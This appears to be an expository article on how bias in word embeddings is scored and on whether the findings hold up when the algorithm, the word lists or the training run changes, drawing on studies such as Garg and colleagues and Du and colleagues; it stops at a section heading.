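# Testing whether word-embedding bias findings depend on the algorithm or the word list

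## How bias is scored in word embeddings

A word embedding is a table that gives every word in a vocabulary a vector, which is a list of numbers, usually about 300 of them. An algorithm computes the numbers from a large body of text (a corpus), using the words that occur near each word. Words with similar surroundings get similar vectors, so in a typical table the vector for "France" is close to those for "Austria" and "Italy". Engineers developed embeddings for search, translation and other language software. From about 2016, researchers also began to use them to measure stereotypes.

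If the vector for "nurse" lies closer to the vector for "she" than to the vector for "he", the corpus probably links nursing with women. The size of the gap is a bias score, which researchers can compare across occupations or decades. "Bias" here means only an unequal association. Both "queen", which is female by definition, and "nurse", which is linked with women by custom, get a score, so the researcher has to decide which of them is a stereotype.

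To score bias in a text, a researcher has to choose an algorithm, run it on the text, pick words to stand for women and men, pick occupations or adjectives to score, and apply a formula. Each step can change the result. Early studies mostly left it to their appendices to examine how much the result changes and whether published findings still hold.

### From text to vectors

Three algorithms account for most of the work on bias. SGNS, or skip-gram with negative sampling, is a form of word2vec, a family of methods from Google. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, set out how it works. The program moves through the text word by word and treats the few words on either side as context. Every word has two vectors, one for when it stands at the centre and one for when it serves as context. When a centre word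 $w$ and a context word $c$ occur together, the program raises the dot product of their vectors (multiply matching numbers, then add up). It also draws $k$ words at random and lowers the dot product of $w$ with each of them. In symbols, each step increases

$$\log \sigma(\vec c\cdot\vec w)+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\sigma(-\vec n_i\cdot\vec w),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where the $n_i$ are the random, "negative" words. Mikolov and colleagues found 5 to 20 of them useful for small corpora and as few as 2 to 5 enough for large ones. The random draws spare the program a sum over the whole vocabulary, which can run to millions of words. After training, researchers usually keep the centre-word vectors and drop the others.

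GloVe, short for "global vectors", begins by counting. One pass through the corpus fills a table in which the entry $X_{ij}$ records how often word $j$ occurs near word $i$. The algorithm then looks for vectors whose dot products match the logarithms of these counts, by making

$$\sum_{i,j} f(X_{ij})\left(\vec w_i\cdot\vec c_j+b_i+b'_j-\log X_{ij}\right)^2$$

as small as possible. The terms $b_i$ and $b'_j$ are single numbers that absorb the general frequency of each word, and the weight $f$ keeps rare pairs from counting for much. Stanford NLP, the group that distributes GloVe, traces the method to the observation that ratios of co-occurrence are informative. How much more often "nurse" occurs near "she" than near "he" is more telling than either count alone.

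An SVD embedding also begins with counts but converts them to pointwise mutual information (PMI), which for a word $w$ and context word $c$ is $\log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$. If "nurse" and "she" occur together twice as often as chance predicts, their PMI is $\log 2$, or 0.69. Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, subtract a small constant from each value and set any negative results to zero. They factorise the resulting matrix by singular value decomposition, $M=U\Sigma V^{\top}$, keep the 300 strongest dimensions, and use each word's row of $U\Sigma^{\gamma}$ as its vector. The exponent $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, stops the strongest dimensions from dominating the rest. Because negative values are set to zero, a word that seldom occurs near "he" gets the same entry as a word that occurs there about as often as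 chance predicts.

The three methods are more alike than these descriptions suggest. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) explain in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* that SGNS implicitly factorises a matrix of PMI values, each lowered by $\log k$, and GloVe a matrix of log counts. All three methods therefore compress a very large table of co-occurrences into a few hundred dimensions and lose some detail. They differ in how much weight they give to rare pairs and how they treat words that occur together less than chance predicts, so there is no strong reason to expect the same bias score from each.

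### A century of American stereotypes

In the best-known historical application, *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) asked whether embeddings from old texts could show how American stereotypes of women and ethnic minorities changed over the twentieth century. For a recent snapshot, they used pretrained word2vec vectors from about 100 billion words of Google News. For the history, they used SGNS vectors, one set per decade, that Hamilton and colleagues had trained on Google Books and the Corpus of Historical American English (COHA). They also trained their own GloVe vectors on *New York Times* articles from 1988 to 2005 to track the association of Islam with terrorism.

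Scores of this kind need an outside check, which the US census provides for occupations. For each occupation, Garg and colleagues computed the percentage of workers who were women minus the percentage who were men, and compared it with the occupation's bias score. In the Google News vectors, the census figure accounts for about half of the variation in the scores ($r^2=0.499$), and the two also correlate in every decade from 1910 to 1990. Occupations on average lie closer to words for men, but the gap narrows from the 1950s onward as women's share of the jobs rises. On this basis, Garg and colleagues also study adjectives, for which the historical record is much thinner, and report shifts in how women were described around the 1960s and 1970s and how Asian Americans were described in the 1960s and 1980s.

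The historical vectors for different decades are not on the same axes, since training can leave a decade's whole table rotated. This does not affect the bias scores, because they use only the distances between words in the same decade, which rotation leaves unchanged. However, neighbouring decades are not fully separate measurements, because Hamilton and colleagues started each decade's SGNS training from the vectors of the decade before. In their appendix, Garg and colleagues repeat many of the analyses with other algorithms, lists and formulas, and print the word lists in full, which makes their study a good one to re-examine.

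### Group words and target words

A bias score is calculated from group words and target words. Group words stand for a social group. Garg and colleagues use twenty for men, including "he", "son", "father" and "uncle", and twenty for women, including "she", "daughter", "mother" and "aunt". Target words are the words whose association with the groups is being measured, here 76 occupations or a few hundred adjectives. A matched pair of group words, such as "she" and "he", is called a base pair.

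Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, give the usual reason for using lists of words instead of just "woman" and "man". Most words have several meanings, so comparing two single words is noisy, and a small list should even out the noise. They took every list from an earlier psychological study, which protects against choosing words to suit the result but doesn't guarantee that the words suit a corpus.

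Ethnic groups are harder to represent than genders because English has no ethnic pronouns, so Garg and colleagues used surnames. For the Asian list, for example, they collected the surnames with the highest share of Asian bearers and those with the most Asian bearers from national data, then kept the twenty that occurred most often in the historical vectors. The resulting names are mostly Chinese. The same procedure gave almost the same names for Black Americans as for White Americans, so the study leaves out Black Americans. The choice of group words can therefore determine which groups a study covers.

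These terms vary from paper to paper. Many authors call group words "seeds". Garg and colleagues call target words "neutral words", meaning words that are not gendered or ethnic by definition. "Target" and "attribute" cause the most confusion. They come from the Implicit Association Test, which measures how fast people sort words into paired categories. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) adapted the test to embeddings. Its worked description has occupations as targets and words like "man" and "woman" as attributes. In its results, though, male and female names are the targets in the career and family test, and gender terms are the attributes in the mathematics and arts test. *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019), which extends the test to other languages, gives male and female names as its example of targets,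 and the thesis *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) gives male and female words. Readers therefore need to check a paper's word lists to see what it means by "target words".

### The scoring formulas

Most formulas start from one of two measures of closeness. The Euclidean distance $\lVert\vec u-\vec v\rVert$ is the straight-line distance between the tips of two vectors, and is small when words are close. The cosine similarity $\cos(\vec u,\vec v)=\frac{\vec u\cdot\vec v}{\lVert\vec u\rVert\,\lVert\vec v\rVert}$ depends only on the angle between the vectors, and is large when words are close, with a maximum of 1. Many studies first scale every vector to length 1, which makes the cosine equal to the dot product.

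Garg and colleagues use distances. They scale the vectors to length 1 and average the vectors of each group's words into one group vector. The relative norm distance of a set $M$ of target words is then

$$\sum_{m\in M}\left(\lVert \vec m-\vec v_1\rVert-\lVert \vec m-\vec v_2\rVert\right),$$

where $\vec v_1$ is the average vector of group one and $\vec v_2$ that of group two. A positive score means that the target words lie closer to group two. With men as group one and women as group two, positive is towards women, which is also how the paper's figures work. (The figures plot averages over the target words and not sums, so that lists of different lengths are comparable.) The overview at the front of the paper has the sign the wrong way round. It defines the score as the distance for women minus the distance for men and reads a negative value as closer to men, whereas a smaller distance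 to women would make that value negative. The equation is the version to follow.

In a two-dimensional toy example, let "man" be $(1,0)$, "woman" $(0,1)$ and "nurse" $(0.6,0.8)$, all of length 1. The distance from "nurse" to "man" is $\sqrt{0.4^2+0.8^2}=0.894$, and the distance from "nurse" to "woman" is $\sqrt{0.6^2+0.2^2}=0.632$. The score is $0.894-0.632=0.262$, a bias towards "woman".

To compare three groups at once, Garg and colleagues score a word for each group by taking its average distance to the other two groups and subtracting its distance to that group. A positive score means the word is closer to that group than to the other two on average. A word can score high for two groups, as "mason" does for Hispanic and White surnames.

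The cosine word association does the same job with angles. For a target word $w$ and two sets of group words $A$ and $B$ it is

$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\vec w,\vec a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\vec w,\vec b).$$

With $A$ for women and $B$ for men, "nurse" gets $0.8-0.6=0.2$, again towards woman. For single unit vectors the two approaches must agree on direction, because $\lVert\vec u-\vec v\rVert=\sqrt{2-2\cos(\vec u,\vec v)}$, so a higher cosine means a shorter distance. With whole lists they can differ slightly, since the average of several unit vectors is shorter than 1 and its length affects the distance. In practice this hardly matters for ranking target words, and Garg and colleagues report correlations above 0.95 between their score and a cosine version in most cases. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (Zhang, Sneyd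 and Stevenson, 2020) points out that with one base pair and normalised vectors the word association also equals "direct bias", an earlier measure that Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed in 2016. Papers that list the two as separate methods may therefore be calculating the same score twice.

Caliskan and colleagues built the cosine association into the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$, of equal size. Let $s_w$ be short for the association $s(w,A,B)$ of a target word $w$. The test statistic is the total of these scores in the first set minus the total in the second,

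$$S=\sum_{w\in X}s_w-\sum_{w\in Y}s_w,$$

from which a permutation test gives a p-value, and the effect size is

$$d=\frac{\bar s_X-\bar s_Y}{\mathrm{SD}},$$

where $\bar s_X$ and $\bar s_Y$ are the average scores in the two sets and $\mathrm{SD}$ is the standard deviation of the scores of all the target words together.

Some later works, including *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias*, write the statistic with means instead of sums, which changes its size but not its sign. Caliskan and colleagues found an effect size of 1.81, close to the maximum of 2, for male against female names and career against family words. Because $d$ measures how cleanly the two sets of target words separate relative to the spread of their scores, a value this high does not necessarily mean a very strong stereotype. If the toy example also includes "engineer" at $(0.8,0.6)$, that word's association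 is $-0.2$, which differs from that of "nurse" by 0.4. The standard deviation of the two scores is 0.2, so $d$ is already 2. It would still be 2 if both words were much closer to the midpoint between "man" and "woman", as long as they stayed on opposite sides. WEAT effect sizes therefore can't be compared directly with relative norm distances or with effect sizes from experiments on people.

For single words, Caliskan and colleagues use a variant called the Word Embedding Factual Association Test. They divide $s(w,A,B)$ by the standard deviation of the word's cosines with all the group words, then relate the result to an outside fact, such as the percentage of women in an occupation.

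Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed the relational inner product association (RIPA) as a replacement for WEAT. For one base pair $(x,y)$ it is

$$\mathrm{RIPA}(w)=\vec w\cdot\frac{\vec x-\vec y}{\lVert\vec x-\vec y\rVert}.$$

Geometrically, RIPA measures how far $w$ extends along the direction from $y$ to $x$. With woman as $x$ and man as $y$, "nurse" scores $0.2/1.414=0.141$. With several base pairs, the first principal component of the difference vectors (the direction along which they mostly point) replaces the single difference. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave the word vectors at their original lengths because they hold that length carries information, so a longer vector in the same direction gets a proportionally larger score. Their main argument for RIPA is that it has a meaning outside the vector space. If SGNS vectors reproduced the corpus statistics without error, RIPA would be proportional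 to $\log\frac{p(w|x)}{p(w|y)}$, the log ratio of how often $w$ appears near "woman" to how often it appears near "man". Real vectors have errors, but this still shows what RIPA would measure without them, whereas the distance score has no interpretation this direct.

The neighbourhood bias metric, which Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg introduced in 2019, takes a different route. One finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of the target word, usually 100, sorts them by cosine association into those that lean towards women and those that lean towards men, and computes

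$$\mathrm{NBM}(w)=\frac{|\text{female-leaning}|-|\text{male-leaning}|}{k}.$$

If 60 of the neighbours of "nurse" lean towards women and 40 towards men, the score is 0.2. The metric is meant to detect cases where a word's neighbours are gendered even though the word itself is equally close to "she" and "he". It still needs a base pair to classify the neighbours. The sign again depends on the paper. Zhang and colleagues subtract male from female, as above, while Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) do the reverse in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*.

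### What the analyst chooses

A single bias score thus depends on at least six choices. The table lists the choices Garg and colleagues made in their main gender analysis alongside alternatives that they or others have used.

| Choice | Main analysis in Garg and colleagues | Other options in use |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Google News; Google Books and COHA by decade | Wikipedia, Common Crawl (a crawl of the web), Reddit |
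| Algorithm | SGNS and other word2vec vectors | GloVe, SVD |
| Training run | One published set of vectors per corpus or decade | Many runs with different random seeds, as in Du and colleagues |
| Group words | Twenty words per gender, averaged | Single base pairs, as in Zhang and colleagues |
| Target words | 76 occupations; several lists of adjectives | 320 occupations; topics such as science or family |
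| Formula | Relative norm distance | Cosine association, RIPA, neighbourhood bias metric |

A specification is one complete set of such choices. Three algorithms, ten base pairs and four formulas make 120 specifications for one corpus and one list of occupations. Retraining the embeddings multiplies that number, as do smaller decisions such as whether to lowercase the text or how wide a window counts as "near". A published result normally comes from one or a few specifications.

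Whether the choice matters is first a question of reliability, the extent to which a measure gives the same result when conditions that should not matter are changed. Du and colleagues stress that researchers cannot observe bias directly. Researchers infer it from the vectors, and that inference can carry measurement error. Du and colleagues borrow three kinds of reliability from measurement theory. Test-retest reliability is agreement between training runs that differ only in their random seed. Inter-rater consistency is agreement between formulas, which take the place of human raters. Internal consistency is agreement within a list, either among target words on one topic or among base pairs.

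Validity is the extent to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure, and a reliable score can lack it. In the Google News vectors, for example, the occupation most closely associated with White surnames is "smith". That association would probably reappear after any retraining and with most lists of White surnames, but it arises because Smith is itself a common White surname. Garg and colleagues drop the word from their regressions for that reason. A similar mistake would be harder to see with an adjective such as "sensitive" or "passive". Zhang and colleagues treat it as an open question whether bias scores in general reflect stereotypes in the text, by-products of the embedding process, or noise.

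The main concern here is that a finding may be an artefact of the word lists, meaning that it disappears or reverses under other lists that represent the same concept equally well. A "finding" is the claim a researcher draws from the scores, such as a direction, a correlation or a trend. The claim that a word leans towards women still stands if its score falls from 0.26 to 0.20 under a new list, but not if it falls to $-0.05$. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, "surgeon" leans towards men under RIPA with the base pair she and he, but towards women with woman and man. Neither pair seems to represent gender better than the other, so a claim about the gender of "surgeon" that rests on only one of them is unreliable.

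The difficult part of the definition is "equally well", which no formula can settle. Zhang and colleagues include Mary and John among their ten base pairs, but a reversal under that pair would be weaker evidence against a finding, because the two names are also associated with religion and generation. Without limits on the choice of lists, critics could make almost any finding fail, and defenders could save it by rejecting the critics' lists. The fair procedure is to justify the alternative lists before computing their scores, and on grounds other than those scores. Even then, survival is evidence only that a finding is reliable, not that it measures bias. The link between "smith" and White surnames would probably survive, even though "smith" is itself a surname.

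## Retraining the same algorithm

SGNS and GloVe both use random numbers, so training either one twice on the same text gives slightly different vectors. If a bias score falls from 0.26 to 0.20 when a researcher swaps one word list for another, the drop may have little to do with the lists. In vectors from a second run, it could be twice as large or absent. Before attributing a difference to a word list, a formula or an algorithm, a researcher needs to know how much scores vary when all three stay the same.

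### Why two runs differ

SGNS starts with random vectors and draws its negative words at random. It also skips part of the text at random, so that very common words don't swamp the rest and close neighbours count for more than distant ones. *The Influence of Down-Sampling Strategies on SVD Word Embedding Stability* (Hellrich, Kampe and Hahn, 2018) gives the rules for this down-sampling. With a window of $s$ words on either side, SGNS keeps a context word at distance $d$ with probability $(s+1-d)/s$. If a word's share $r$ of the text exceeds a threshold $t$, SGNS keeps each occurrence with probability $\sqrt{t/r}$. With the paper's SGNS settings, $s=5$ and $t=10^{-4}$, a context word five places away is kept one time in five, and a word that makes up 1% of the text is kept one time in ten. Two runs therefore learn from different selections of the same sentences. Document order can matter too,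 because SGNS adjusts its vectors as it moves through the text.

GloVe works from a table of counts, so the order of the documents makes no difference. It uses fractional counts, in which a distant neighbour adds less than a close one, instead of skipping words at random. But the vectors still start from random numbers, and the program works through the table in random order.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) needs no random starting values, so the same matrix gives the same vectors every time unless the software uses a randomised shortcut. Any other randomness in an SVD embedding comes from building the matrix. A widely used implementation offers random down-sampling or none, and Hellrich and colleagues added a version that uses fractional counts, as GloVe does. They trained ten models of each kind and compared the ten nearest neighbours of the 1,000 most frequent words. Their stability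 figure is the number of neighbours that appear in every run divided by the number that appear in at least one run, averaged over the words. The table gives this figure for COHA texts from the 2000s (28 million words) and for Wikipedia (1.7 billion). For each corpus, it covers runs on identical text and runs that each used a different random sample of the documents.

| Algorithm | COHA, same text | COHA, resampled | Wikipedia, same text | Wikipedia, resampled |
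|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD, no down-sampling | 1.000 | 0.310 | 1.000 | 0.635 |
| SVD, random down-sampling | 0.324 | 0.198 | 0.714 | 0.604 |
| SVD, fractional counts | 1.000 | 0.329 | 1.000 | 0.651 |
| SGNS | 0.288 | 0.091 | 0.488 | 0.501 |
| GloVe | 0.808 | 0.330 | 0.666 | 0.486 |

On COHA, changing a single setting reduces SVD's stability from perfect to about the level of SGNS. Earlier studies disagreed about whether SVD embeddings are stable, and Hellrich and colleagues attribute the disagreement to this setting. If a paper reports only that it used "SVD", readers can't tell whether they can reproduce the vectors. Stability also doesn't guarantee quality. GloVe was much more stable than SGNS on COHA, but its similarities agreed less well with human judgements on all four tests that Hellrich and colleagues used.

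A researcher can make SGNS repeatable by fixing the random seed, the number from which the computer generates all its random draws, or by downloading a pretrained embedding. Both methods preserve the result of one random run, which Du and colleagues, borrowing a phrase from earlier work, call "fixed randomness". Repeating the calculations of Garg and colleagues with the published vectors therefore gives the same scores, which confirms the arithmetic but does not show how much the scores would vary across training runs. In the historical vectors, each decade's training built on the previous decade's result, so chance variation in one run can also carry over into the next. A smooth trend across decades is therefore weaker evidence of low noise than it looks.

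### How far bias scores move between runs

Neighbour lists are a harsh test, since a tiny change in cosine can push a word from tenth place to eleventh. Du and colleagues tested bias scores directly. They trained SGNS and GloVe 32 times each on three corpora, changing only the random seed. Two of the corpora were a year of posts from the Reddit forums AskScience (158 million words) and AskHistorians (137 million words), and the third was WikiText-103, which consists of Wikipedia articles. The training produced 192 sets of vectors and took about 500 hours of processor time.

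In each set, they scored five lists of target words against 23 base pairs, using the cosine association, RIPA and the neighbourhood bias metric. Two of the lists, 76 occupations and 230 adjectives, come from Garg and colleagues. The others are 320 occupations from Bolukbasi's work, the 10,000 most frequent words in a large Google corpus, and the full vocabulary of each training corpus.

For one target word and one formula, the result is a table of scores with 23 rows (base pairs) and 32 columns (runs). Du and colleagues summarise each table with an intraclass correlation, a standard measure of agreement between repeated measurements:

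$$\mathrm{ICC}(2,1)=\frac{V_{\text{pairs}}}{V_{\text{pairs}}+V_{\text{runs}}+V_{\text{rest}}}.$$

The three terms divide up the variation in the table. $V_{\text{pairs}}$ comes from differences between base pairs that persist across runs, $V_{\text{runs}}$ from runs that score higher or lower on all base pairs, and $V_{\text{rest}}$ from everything else. The estimates are $V_{\text{pairs}}=(P-E)/k$, $V_{\text{runs}}=(R-E)/n$ and $V_{\text{rest}}=E$, where $P$, $R$ and $E$ are the mean squares for the base pairs, the runs and the remainder, $k$ is the number of runs and $n$ is the number of rows. (Du and colleagues combine these into a single fraction and print $t$, their symbol for the number of target words, where $n$ belongs.) The coefficient equals 1 if every run gives identical scores and falls towards 0 as differences between runs account for more of the variation.

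The numbers in the name identify one of six versions of the coefficient. The "2" means the runs are a random sample and the result should also hold for other runs. The "1" means the coefficient describes a single run rather than the average of several, which suits a field where most researchers train or download one set of vectors. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.5 are poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good, and anything higher excellent.

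The coefficient is easy to misread because it compares the noise with the spread between base pairs. For example, a word with three base pairs might score 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 in one run and 0.12, 0.18 and 0.30 in another, which gives a coefficient of 0.99. If it scored 0.19, 0.20 and 0.21 in one run and 0.21, 0.18 and 0.21 in the other, the coefficient would be 0, although the runs differ by the same amounts. Yet a researcher could safely report a score of about 0.2 in the second case. An error bar therefore requires the standard deviation of the score across runs rather than an intraclass correlation.

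With that caution, the results are fairly reassuring, since most target words and most base pairs have coefficients above 0.6, whichever formula Du and colleagues used. Rare words are less reliable. For SGNS on WikiText-103, one of the 10,000 frequent words (0.01%) falls below 0.5, compared with 0.1% of the full vocabulary. Singular base pairs such as boy and girl are more reliable than plural ones such as boys and girls. Cutting the vectors from 300 dimensions to 100, or the training from five passes through the text to three, changed the values but not these patterns.

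Du and colleagues then used a regression to find out what makes a target word's score reliable. The model explains 52% of the variance in test-retest reliability. The choice between SGNS and GloVe accounts for 18%, the corpus for only 1%, and the features of individual words, together with the scoring formula, for 33%. The best predictor among the word features is how far the word's vector moves between runs, but this is nearly the same thing as the reliability being explained. Frequency is more useful in practice because a researcher can look it up before training anything, and more frequent words have more reliable scores. The formula hardly affects reliability, although different formulas often give inconsistent results within a run.

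The 18% is a share of the variance in reliability, so it doesn't mean that switching algorithms changes a bias score by 18%. It is a rough figure because it comes from only two algorithms at their default settings, which included a window of 5 words for SGNS and 15 for GloVe. Some of the apparent effect of the algorithm could therefore be due to the window size, and Du and colleagues warn that their results don't necessarily show which algorithm is more reliable.

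All three corpora contain around 100 million words or more. A decade of COHA is much smaller, so the reassuring result may not apply to Garg and colleagues' historical scores.

### Treating the text as a sample

Repeated runs on one corpus do not capture the error that comes from the choice of documents. A corpus usually contains whatever documents someone happened to keep, scan or include, and a slightly different collection would often have served just as well. Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, therefore treat the corpus as a sample of what its authors could have written and measure the resulting uncertainty with a document bootstrap.

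Each run of the procedure draws $N$ documents at random from a corpus of $N$, putting each back before drawing the next. Some documents come up two or three times, and about a third don't come up at all. The run then trains a new set of vectors on this sample, which makes the procedure slow, and computes the similarity or bias score. The standard deviation of the scores across runs estimates how much the score depends on which documents are in the corpus, and the middle 95% of the scores form an interval.

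To separate this from other causes, Antoniak and Mimno compared models trained on the same documents in a fixed order, on shuffled documents, and on bootstrapped samples of the documents. They trained 50 models in each setting with SGNS, GloVe, an SVD embedding and latent semantic analysis, an older method that factorises a table of words by documents. The six corpora were small, like those social scientists often study: the sports and music sections of the *New York Times* for 2000, two Reddit forums that Du and colleagues later used, and the opinions of two US federal appeals courts. For each corpus, they picked 20 words typical of its topics and computed the cosine similarity of each to every other word.

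Shuffling added little to the variation between plain reruns. Bootstrapping increased the variation for all four algorithms, but least for the SVD embedding. That embedding already varied most on a fixed text because Antoniak and Mimno had turned on random down-sampling. Whole lists of neighbours changed. In SGNS vectors from the Ninth Circuit court, the words closest to "pregnancy" in one bootstrap run included "viability", "abortion" and "fetus", while in another they included "incarceration", "visit" and "arrival". No word appeared in the top ten of all seven runs printed in the paper. Two researchers who each had only one of these runs could have confidently drawn different conclusions about how judges discuss pregnancy.

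The variation grew when Antoniak and Mimno used only a fifth of each corpus, and when they resampled whole documents instead of single sentences. Some words, such as a defendant's name, are frequent in one document and absent from the rest, so a bootstrap sample of documents contains either all of their uses or none. The paper recommends averaging over several bootstrap samples, and Antoniak and Mimno say in their talk notes that about 20 are needed.

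The resampled columns in the table from Hellrich and colleagues are consistent with this. On COHA, the SVD embeddings were perfectly stable on a fixed text, but their stability drops to about 0.3 with resampling. Some of this drop may come from the resampling method, which keeps only one copy of each document and so shrinks the corpus by a third. On Wikipedia, the stability of the SVD embeddings stays above 0.6, and SGNS is no less stable than on a fixed text. With enough text, the random numbers inside SGNS seem to affect its stability more than the choice of documents does.

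A bias score is a difference between similarities, so errors that affect both groups equally cancel out. Averaging over many target words also reduces errors specific to single words. But all the target words share the same group vectors. If one sample of documents pulls the average vector for women towards office work, the scores of many occupations shift together, and averaging over 76 of them leaves much of that shift in place.

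Suppose a word leans towards men by 0.05 on average. If the standard deviation across retrainings on the same text is 0.01, an interval of two standard deviations either way runs from 0.03 to 0.07, and the lean looks reliable. If bootstrapping the documents raises the standard deviation to 0.03, the interval runs from $-0.01$ to 0.11, and the data are compatible with no lean. The bootstrap figure already includes the noise between runs if each round uses a new seed, so adding the two would count that noise twice. Antoniak and Mimno (2021) introduced bootstrapping to bias measurement in *Bad Seeds*, where they trained SGNS on 20 bootstrap samples of each corpus to compare word lists.

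### Error bars without retraining

Bootstrapping a large corpus can take days. In *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2024) took about 40 minutes on 48 processor cores to train a single GloVe model of COHA. They trained 100 of these models to compare bootstrapping with their own method, GloVe-V, which requires only one model.

GloVe-V makes use of the form of the GloVe objective. Once training has finished, one can treat the context vectors $\vec c_j$ and the constants $b_i$ and $b'_j$ as known. Finding the vector $\vec w_i$ of a word is then an ordinary weighted regression of its log co-occurrence counts on the context vectors, and regression theory supplies the uncertainty of the answer:

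$$\Sigma_i=\hat\sigma_i^2\Big(\sum_{j\in K}f(X_{ij})\,\vec c_j\vec c_j^{\,\top}\Big)^{-1},\qquad
\hat\sigma_i^2=\frac{1}{|K|-D}\sum_{j\in K}f(X_{ij})\left(\log X_{ij}-b_i-b'_j-\vec w_i\cdot\vec c_j\right)^2.$$

$K$ is the set of context words that occur near word $i$ at least once, and $D$ is the number of dimensions. The estimate $\hat\sigma_i^2$ is large when the vector reproduces the word's counts badly. The sum in the bracket grows with the amount of data on the word, and the formula inverts this sum, so more data means less uncertainty. The matrix $\Sigma_i$ describes how far the vector could plausibly lie from its estimated position in each direction.

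To get from vectors to a bias score $h$, Vallebueno and colleagues use the delta method. They compute the gradient $\vec d_i$, which records how strongly the score reacts to a small movement of word $i$, and add up the contributions of all the words involved:

$$\mathrm{var}(h)=\sum_i \vec d_i^{\,\top}\,\Sigma_i\,\vec d_i.$$

When a score has no convenient gradient, researchers can repeatedly draw random vectors from the estimated distributions and recompute the score, which still takes far less computation than retraining.

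In COHA text from 1900 to 1999, the WEAT effect size for gender is higher with career and family words than with mathematics and arts words or science and arts words. With GloVe-V intervals, only the difference from mathematics and arts is statistically significant ($p<0.001$). The difference from science and arts could be noise ($p=0.11$).

The method is most useful for surnames, many of which are rare. Vallebueno and colleagues adapted a measure from Garg and colleagues that compares Asian and White surnames by their closeness to 20 words that mark people as outsiders, such as "devious" and "bizarre". Researchers usually drop rare surnames because their vectors are unreliable. GloVe-V lets researchers keep them, with an interval that reflects how little data there is. The choice affects the score, which was higher for frequent Asian surnames than for the full list, probably because the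 most frequent ones belong to historical figures such as Mao.

In a footnote, Vallebueno and colleagues add that separate scores for each decade show no significant trend in anti-Asian bias, and they suggest checking the trends in Garg and colleagues in the same way. The footnote does not refute those trends, because it concerns GloVe vectors and a much wider list of surnames, and a real trend can easily fail to reach significance when the intervals are wide. But Garg and colleagues computed their intervals by resampling words while keeping the vectors fixed, so those intervals don't show whether the trends would pass the suggested check.

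GloVe-V and the document bootstrap measure different things and can disagree in either direction. A rare word that many documents use in the same way has a small bootstrap error, because every sample contains similar evidence, but a large GloVe-V error, because there is little evidence in total. A word that is very common in a handful of documents has a large bootstrap error and a small GloVe-V error. Vallebueno and colleagues recommend the bootstrap for finding out whether a result depends on particular documents, and GloVe-V for significance tests that take the corpus as given.

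GloVe-V needs the table of co-occurrence counts, and it works only for words with more distinct context words than the vectors have dimensions. In a corpus of *New York Times* articles, the second requirement rules out 64% of the vocabulary at 300 dimensions, but only 4% at 50. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) raises the more basic objection that the context vectors are themselves estimates, and concludes that GloVe-V is not a rigorous measure of uncertainty. Vallebueno and colleagues acknowledge that they treat these vectors as constants to keep the calculation manageable. The intervals are therefore probably somewhat too narrow, and they also exclude differences between runs. The 2025 paper proves that standard embedding models are not identified, meaning that different sets of vectors can fit the same data equally well, and proposes Bayesian sampling of the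 vectors instead.

GloVe-V also cannot be used with SGNS, the algorithm behind the historical vectors in Garg and colleagues. Vallebueno and colleagues tried a Bayesian version of SGNS on COHA, but the training failed for rare words and the vectors were poor. They had more success with a cruder check, which compared the dot products of SGNS vectors with the values they should ideally reproduce. The errors were much larger for the 20 Asian surnames of Garg and colleagues than for the White surnames, so any comparison between the two groups relies on considerably noisier vectors for the Asian surnames.

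### Checks on historical corpora

Historians often have little text and no way to get more, so noise is a bigger problem for them than for researchers who train on Wikipedia. *AETAS* (2025), a study of legal language from the 1750s to the 1900s, measures how far the vectors of words like "justice" move between periods. Over three SGNS runs, "justice" moved by 0.40 between the 1750s and the 1850s, with a standard deviation of 0.03, though three runs are few for estimating a standard deviation. In a more informative check, the study splits the texts of each period in half, trains a model on each half, and repeats this 20 times. Word vectors differed by 0.06 to 0.09 on average between halves of the same period, and *AETAS* subtracts this baseline from the change between periods. The study doesn't compute bias scores, but the same design would suit them.

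Other studies check the quality of the vectors rather than their stability. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) trains a separate model for every year from 1900 to 1999 and compares each with human ratings of how similar pairs of words are. The average correlation is 0.42, with higher correlations in years with more text. The study leaves 1999 out of its main analysis because quality drops sharply that year. This check is a sensible filter, but it can't show whether a change in gender bias from one year to the next exceeds the noise, because two runs can match human ratings equally well and still give different bias scores.

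Spelling errors in scanned newspapers complicate the choice of training settings. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (Borenstein, 2024) includes a study of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Caribbean newspapers, first published as *Measuring Intersectional Biases in Historical Documents* (2023). Before applying WEAT, Borenstein and his co-authors trained SGNS five times under each of several settings and compared the 20 nearest neighbours of every word. The average overlap was between 0.55 and 0.66. Splitting words into fragments tended to give more stable vectors, but these placed only about 40% of misspelt test words near their correct forms, against 64% for the best settings with whole words. The team chose whole words despite the lower stability, with an overlap of 0.59.

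The paper describes its results as stable across five runs, but every run used the same text, so the check leaves out the uncertainty that a document bootstrap would reveal. The check was also run on the whole collection of about 13,000 newspaper issues, while the paper shows how bias changed by training separate models for three historical periods. The earliest period has fewer than 1,900 issues, so its scores are probably much noisier than the check suggests.

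## Switching between word2vec, GloVe and SVD

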